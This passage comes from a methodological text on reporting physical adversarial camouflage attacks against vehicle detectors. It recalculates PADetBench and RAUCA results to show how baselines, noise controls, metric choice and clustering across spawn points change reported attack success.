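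The tester should keep the clean, attacked and control frames of each location together when resampling. To get an interval for the difference between camouflage and noise, the tester calculates both rates in every resample and subtracts them. Such differences are often more certain than the rates, because some locations make the car hard to detect in any paint.

This kind of resampling does not account for variation in anything the test kept fixed. The interval in the invented example applies to new locations, but only for the one car model and one optimised pattern tested. To support a claim about cars in general, the tester needs to test several car models and resample those too.

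### *PADetBench*

*PADetBench* is one of the largest published tests of this kind, and it reports more of the baseline than most. It tests 48 detectors against 20 physical attacks on CARLA images of vehicles and people. It also includes a clean set and a random-noise set, and the scenes and cameras are the same across all the sets. It lists every detector's configuration file, and nearly all the file names contain "coco", so the first two rows of the baseline report are easy to fill in.

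It defines attack success as the relative drop in a score, preferably recall. Its argument for recall is reasonable, because an attack that hides objects is meant to raise the share of labelled objects that the detector misses, and that share is one minus recall.

The next table gives recall for eight detectors on the vehicle images at the benchmark's 0.5 setting. ACTIVE is a vehicle camouflage and the strongest attack in the benchmark's vehicle tests. The last three columns are calculated from the published values.

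| Detector | Clean | Random noise | ACTIVE | Relative drop | Absolute drop | Noise minus ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.746 | 0.328 | 0.232 | 69% | 0.514 | 0.096 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.846 | 0.479 | 0.268 | 68% | 0.578 | 0.211 |
| PAFPN | 0.856 | 0.610 | 0.337 | 61% | 0.519 | 0.273 |
| Double Heads | 0.849 | 0.597 | 0.416 | 51% | 0.433 | 0.181 |
| VarifocalNet | 0.977 | 0.802 | 0.486 | 50% | 0.491 | 0.316 |
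| Sparse R-CNN | 0.959 | 0.877 | 0.513 | 47% | 0.446 | 0.364 |
| FreeAnchor | 0.973 | 0.841 | 0.855 | 12% | 0.118 | −0.014 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.975 | 0.979 | 0.967 | 1% | 0.008 | 0.012 |

Among all 48 detectors, DETR has the largest relative drop in recall but only the third-largest absolute drop, because it had the lowest clean recall. Ranking by absolute rather than relative drop also moves VarifocalNet up from eighth to fourth and Double Heads down from seventh to tenth. These changes are modest because most detectors have a clean recall above 0.84.

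Subtracting the noise result changes much more. DETR lost 0.418 of its 0.514 to random noise, so the ACTIVE pattern explains less than a fifth of the drop. Sparse R-CNN ranks eleventh by relative drop but first after this subtraction. FreeAnchor lost slightly more to noise than to the attack. *PADetBench* reports the noise results in its tables, but its success formula uses only the clean ones.

Recall was lower with ACTIVE than with noise for 45 of the 48 detectors, which still supports the claim that ACTIVE's pattern works. But noise lowered recall more than FCA did for 34 detectors, and the two were tied for another two.

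#### What the paired counts could be

Clean and attacked recall again limit the possible values of the conditional success rate. Under ACTIVE, that rate is between 50% and 53% for VarifocalNet, between 68% and 87% for Faster R-CNN, and between 69% and 100% for DETR.

HRNet found 84.4% of the clean cars and 87.5% of the cars covered in 3D²Fool, a pattern designed to mislead depth estimation, so it detected at least 3% of the cars only with the pattern. In the tests on people, some attacks had negative success rates. A negative rate means that the detector found more people with the attack than without it, not that the attack was "less effective than random guessing", as *PADetBench* describes it.

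The benchmark's code and datasets are public, so anyone can rerun a detector and obtain the four paired counts. A reader who needs the conditional rate for that detector can calculate it from those counts.

#### Is 0.5 a confidence threshold?

*PADetBench* describes mAP50 as AP at "the confidence threshold of 0.5", and its 50:95 scores as averages over confidence thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. In standard usage, these are IoU thresholds, and *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) defines AP@0.5 this way. *PADetBench* also builds its evaluation on MMDetection, a detection toolbox whose standard COCO metrics vary the IoU threshold. The description is therefore probably a slip, and the reported scores support this.

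On clean cars, average recall over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 is 0.303 for Faster R-CNN, 0.364 for YOLOv5 and 0.401 for FCOS, which is between 36% and 41% of each detector's recall at an IoU of 0.5. A confidence threshold is unlikely to affect the three so evenly, because they score their boxes differently. A mismatch between CARLA's labelled boxes and the visible cars would affect them all alike. If that is the cause, many correct boxes match the labels only loosely, and a slight shift under attack can turn a detection into a miss.

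The slip matters because *PADetBench* introduces the 50:95 scores to capture attacks that lower the detector's confidence in a car without pushing it below the threshold. Averages over IoU cut-offs capture badly fitting boxes instead, so the benchmark needs saved confidence scores to measure the drop in confidence.

It also matters for reading the recall figures. MMDetection's standard recall has no confidence cut-off of 0.5, so a car counts as found even if its only good box scores 0.05. A comparison with AP, which also reflects false boxes, shows how different the picture can be:

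| Detector | Recall, clean → ACTIVE | Relative drop | AP, clean → ACTIVE | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.846 → 0.268 | 68% | 0.772 → 0.141 | 82% |
| YOLOv5 | 0.975 → 0.967 | 1% | 0.886 → 0.744 | 16% |
| DDQ | 0.983 → 0.972 | 1% | 0.809 → 0.457 | 44% |
| DAB-DETR | 0.980 → 0.928 | 5% | 0.838 → 0.194 | 77% |

*PADetBench* singles out DDQ as notably robust. Its recall supports this, but the same texture reduced its AP by 44%. DAB-DETR appears almost unaffected when measured by recall, but is among the worst affected when measured by AP. Both belong to a family of detectors that return a fixed number of boxes for every image, many with very low scores, so one of them may well cover the car whatever its paint. A driving system depends on how many of these cars would still be detected at a decision threshold of 0.5, which neither the recall nor the AP column shows.

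The choice of score also affects one of the benchmark's headline statements. In discussing figures based on recall, the benchmark reports that some attacks, such as ACTIVE, achieve success rates above 70%. But the highest value in its recall table for vehicles is 69%, for DETR under ACTIVE. When success is measured by AP, ACTIVE exceeds 70% against many detectors, including Faster R-CNN and DAB-DETR.

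#### Three spawn points

Each attack's dataset has 7,200 images, one for each combination of three objects, ten weather settings, two camera heights, eight directions, five distances and three spawn points (where the simulator places the object). If the images were independent, the margin of error would be at most about one percentage point.

When n images come in clusters of m, the effective sample size is roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ measures how similar outcomes are within a cluster, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical outcomes. Here each spawn point is a cluster of 2,400 images. If ρ were only 0.05, a modest value invented for illustration, the 7,200 images would provide about as much information as 60 independent ones, and the margin of error could reach 13 points. Three locations are also too few for a bootstrap, because one resample in nine would consist of the same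 location three times. Reporting the results for each spawn point separately would be better.

Comparisons between textures are more reliable, since every texture appears in the same views. The 0.364 difference between noise and ACTIVE for Sparse R-CNN is unlikely to be due to the choice of locations, but a difference of 0.01 between two robust detectors could easily be.

Attack success also depends on the range of viewing conditions. *PADetBench* finds attacks weaker than the original papers reported, and attributes this to stronger detectors and harder conditions. When it removed rain, snow, fog, night and distant positions, several attacks became notably more effective against YOLOv7. Success rates from both settings can be correct, so any claim about attack success has to include the test conditions.

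A careful summary of the benchmark result would be, "In CARLA images from three locations, the recall of a COCO-trained Faster R-CNN fell from 0.85 to 0.27 with ACTIVE and to 0.48 with random noise, counting boxes at any confidence." This summary still lacks the clean scores on photographs, a decision threshold, the distribution of confidence scores and an uncertainty interval.

### Averages over a few detectors

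Earlier benchmarks were much smaller. According to *PADetBench*, DCI, an older dataset generated with CARLA, came with experiments on three detectors and three physical attacks. An average drop over three detectors depends heavily on which detectors were chosen.

The same ACTIVE camouflage causes an average relative drop in recall of 66% for DETR, Faster R-CNN and PAFPN, but only 2% for YOLOv5, DDQ and RTMDet. A paper that reports an average AP drop should therefore also list the clean and attacked AP for each detector, so that readers can recalculate the relative drops and see whether one weak victim produced most of the effect.

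Averaging has a second ambiguity. Suppose AP falls from 0.90 to 0.60 for one detector and from 0.30 to 0.05 for another. The mean of the two relative drops is 58%, but the relative drop in mean AP is 46%. Either is acceptable if the paper states which one it reports.

### Camouflage tables for RAUCA

Zhou and colleagues extend RAUCA, the camouflage that suppressed DETR in all nine weather settings of the ALLUDE comparison. They optimise it against YOLOv3 and test it on six detectors trained on COCO. They report AP at an IoU of 0.5 because it is a standard measure that reflects both precision and recall. Their tables also give AP for the car in normal paint and in a random texture.

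One of the RAUCA test sets has 7,593 CARLA images of an Audi E-Tron in 16 weather conditions not used to optimise the camouflage. The table gives the results for the final version of RAUCA, with the drops calculated from the published values.

| Detector | Normal paint | Random texture | RAUCA | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Drop relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.591 | 0.541 | 0.012 | 0.579 | 98% | 98% |
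| YOLOX | 0.828 | 0.715 | 0.187 | 0.641 | 77% | 74% |
| Deformable DETR | 0.739 | 0.538 | 0.043 | 0.696 | 94% | 92% |
| Dynamic R-CNN | 0.771 | 0.619 | 0.113 | 0.658 | 85% | 82% |
| Sparse R-CNN | 0.672 | 0.570 | 0.083 | 0.589 | 88% | 85% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.774 | 0.562 | 0.068 | 0.706 | 91% | 88% |

YOLOv3 has the smallest absolute drop in AP and the largest relative drop. The absolute drop is small only because YOLOv3's clean AP is 0.591, the lowest of the six. The relative drop gives the more sensible ranking, since RAUCA was built to defeat YOLOv3.

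The random texture lowers average AP from 0.729 to 0.591, while RAUCA lowers it to 0.084, which confirms that the optimisation matters. No plausible formula would make RAUCA look weak in the simulator. DAS, an older camouflage that covers only part of the car, lowers average AP only to 0.671, so it works less well than the random texture, as Zhou and colleagues point out.

The size of an improvement over earlier work is easy to misread. The RAUCA paper states that RAUCA outperforms ACTIVE by 16% on YOLOv3. AP was 0.176 with ACTIVE and 0.012 with RAUCA, so the 16 is a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, AP was 93% lower with RAUCA than with ACTIVE. Relative to normal paint, ACTIVE lowered AP by 70% and RAUCA by 98%, a gap of 28 points. Reporting both AP values, as in "lowered AP from 0.176 to 0.012", avoids this ambiguity.

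Averages are worth recalculating too. The printed average for DTA, another camouflage, is 0.287, but its six values average 0.334. The correction doesn't change the ranking of the methods, but someone who copied the printed average would overstate the attack's effect.

#### One camouflage, two verdicts

Faster R-CNN appears in both this paper and *PADetBench*, with COCO training and the same toolbox. Its clean AP is almost identical in the two, but the other values are not:

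| Texture | AP in *PADetBench* | AP in Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clean or normal paint | 0.772 | 0.774 |
| Random | 0.375 | 0.562 |
| FCA | 0.509 | 0.453 |
| ACTIVE | 0.141 | 0.201 |

FCA does worse than noise in *PADetBench* but better in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. The vehicles, locations and weather differ, and the weights may too, but the results in the table differ most for the random texture. A matching clean baseline therefore doesn't make two tests comparable. Reports need to describe the noise pattern as fully as the attack, and preferably include the image file. Until someone runs FCA and several noise textures in the same scenes, we can only say that FCA's advantage over noise depends on the test.

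#### Photographs without a control

Zhou and colleagues also photographed 1:12 scale models of the car, with 576 images per camouflage in sunlight, shadow and dim light. The normal model car had an AP of 0.863 to 0.959, depending on the detector, compared with 0.591 to 0.828 in the unseen-weather CARLA images. The paper reports clean scores for both photographs and rendered frames, which few attack papers do. The difference between the scores can't be attributed to rendering, because the CARLA images also differ in weather and show a full-sized car.

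The photographs include no random texture, so the drops in that test combine the effects of repainting and optimisation. The same is true of the paper's simulated tests on other vehicles, where average AP fell from 0.949 to 0.155 for a plane and from 0.701 to 0.111 for an Audi A2. The absolute drops differ by 20 points, but the relative drops are both 84%.

Readers can't tell from AP values alone how many frames the attack changed from detected to missed, or at what threshold. To calculate the interval, they would also need results grouped by car location. The main claim could read: "In simulated weather not used for optimisation, RAUCA lowered mean AP over six COCO-trained detectors from 0.73 to 0.08, while a random texture lowered it to 0.59."

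### Headline gains in success rate

Many readers first see a result as a gain reported in an abstract. For example, *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang et al., 2025) reports that its method raises the attack success rate by an average of 13.46% across distances and 11.03% across angles over the previous state of the art.

Measuring attack success across distances and angles is a sound way to test their method, which addresses problems caused by both. A distant car covers few pixels, so each optimisation step updates only scattered points of its texture, and different viewing angles can produce opposing updates to the same point. Their method spreads the updates to neighbouring points and removes the conflicts between angles.

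A gain of 13.46% can be absolute or relative. If the earlier method succeeded in 50% of frames, the new one could succeed in 63.5% (13.46 percentage points more) or 56.7% (13.46% more than the earlier rate). Quoting both success rates removes the ambiguity.

An average across distances also depends on whether the success rate counts clean misses as successes, since these become more common as the car gets smaller in the image. Suppose a victim detects every clean car at 5 metres and 40% at 20 metres, and the attack hides half of the detected cars at both distances without causing any new detections. The conditional rate is 50% at both distances, while the raw rate rises from 50% to 80% and averages 65%. A reader who sees only the raw rate could therefore conclude that a camouflage works best at long range when its effect is the same at every distance.

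The difference between two methods' success rates is more reliable than either rate alone, because both rates include the same clean misses. The difference can still be misleading, since frames that the victim always misses count as successes for both methods, and many such frames shrink the gap between the raw rates. To support a claim about distance, a paper should report the clean detection rate and both methods' success rates at each distance, along with results for a control texture.

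### Attack, weather and the whole vehicle

*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes physical attacks in a wider safety benchmark that also covers natural distribution shift, such as severe weather and overexposed cameras, and traffic situations designed to cause accidents. Li, Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary routes are too easy to reveal how safe a system is, and that an error in a perception model doesn't necessarily affect the whole vehicle. Their framework therefore tests perception models separately and also measures collisions and route completion.

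When an attack is tested in bad weather, its measured effect depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a detector finds 190 of 200 cars in clear weather, 80 in fog, and 40 in the same fog with camouflage. Detections fall by 79% relative to clear weather, but by 50% relative to fog without camouflage. Only the second figure isolates the effect of the camouflage. A paper can legitimately report the first as a worst case for fog and camouflage combined, but not as an attack success rate.

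Success rates based on counts often take the form (n0 − n1)/n0, where n0 is the number of objects detected before the attack and n1 is the number detected after it. The result depends on which objects n1 includes. In the invented baseline report, n0 is 300 cars. If n1 includes every car detected under attack, it is 132, and the formula gives the relative drop of 56%. If n1 includes only the cars from the original 300 that the victim still detects, it is 120, and the formula gives the conditional rate of 60%.

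If the paper also gives n0 and the total number of labelled objects, a reader can recover the clean detection rate. A claim about perception should name the detector and state the weather, as in "in fog, the camouflage lowered detections from 80 to 40 of 200 cars". A claim about the vehicle should use the collision rate without the attack, on the same routes and in the same weather, as its clean baseline.
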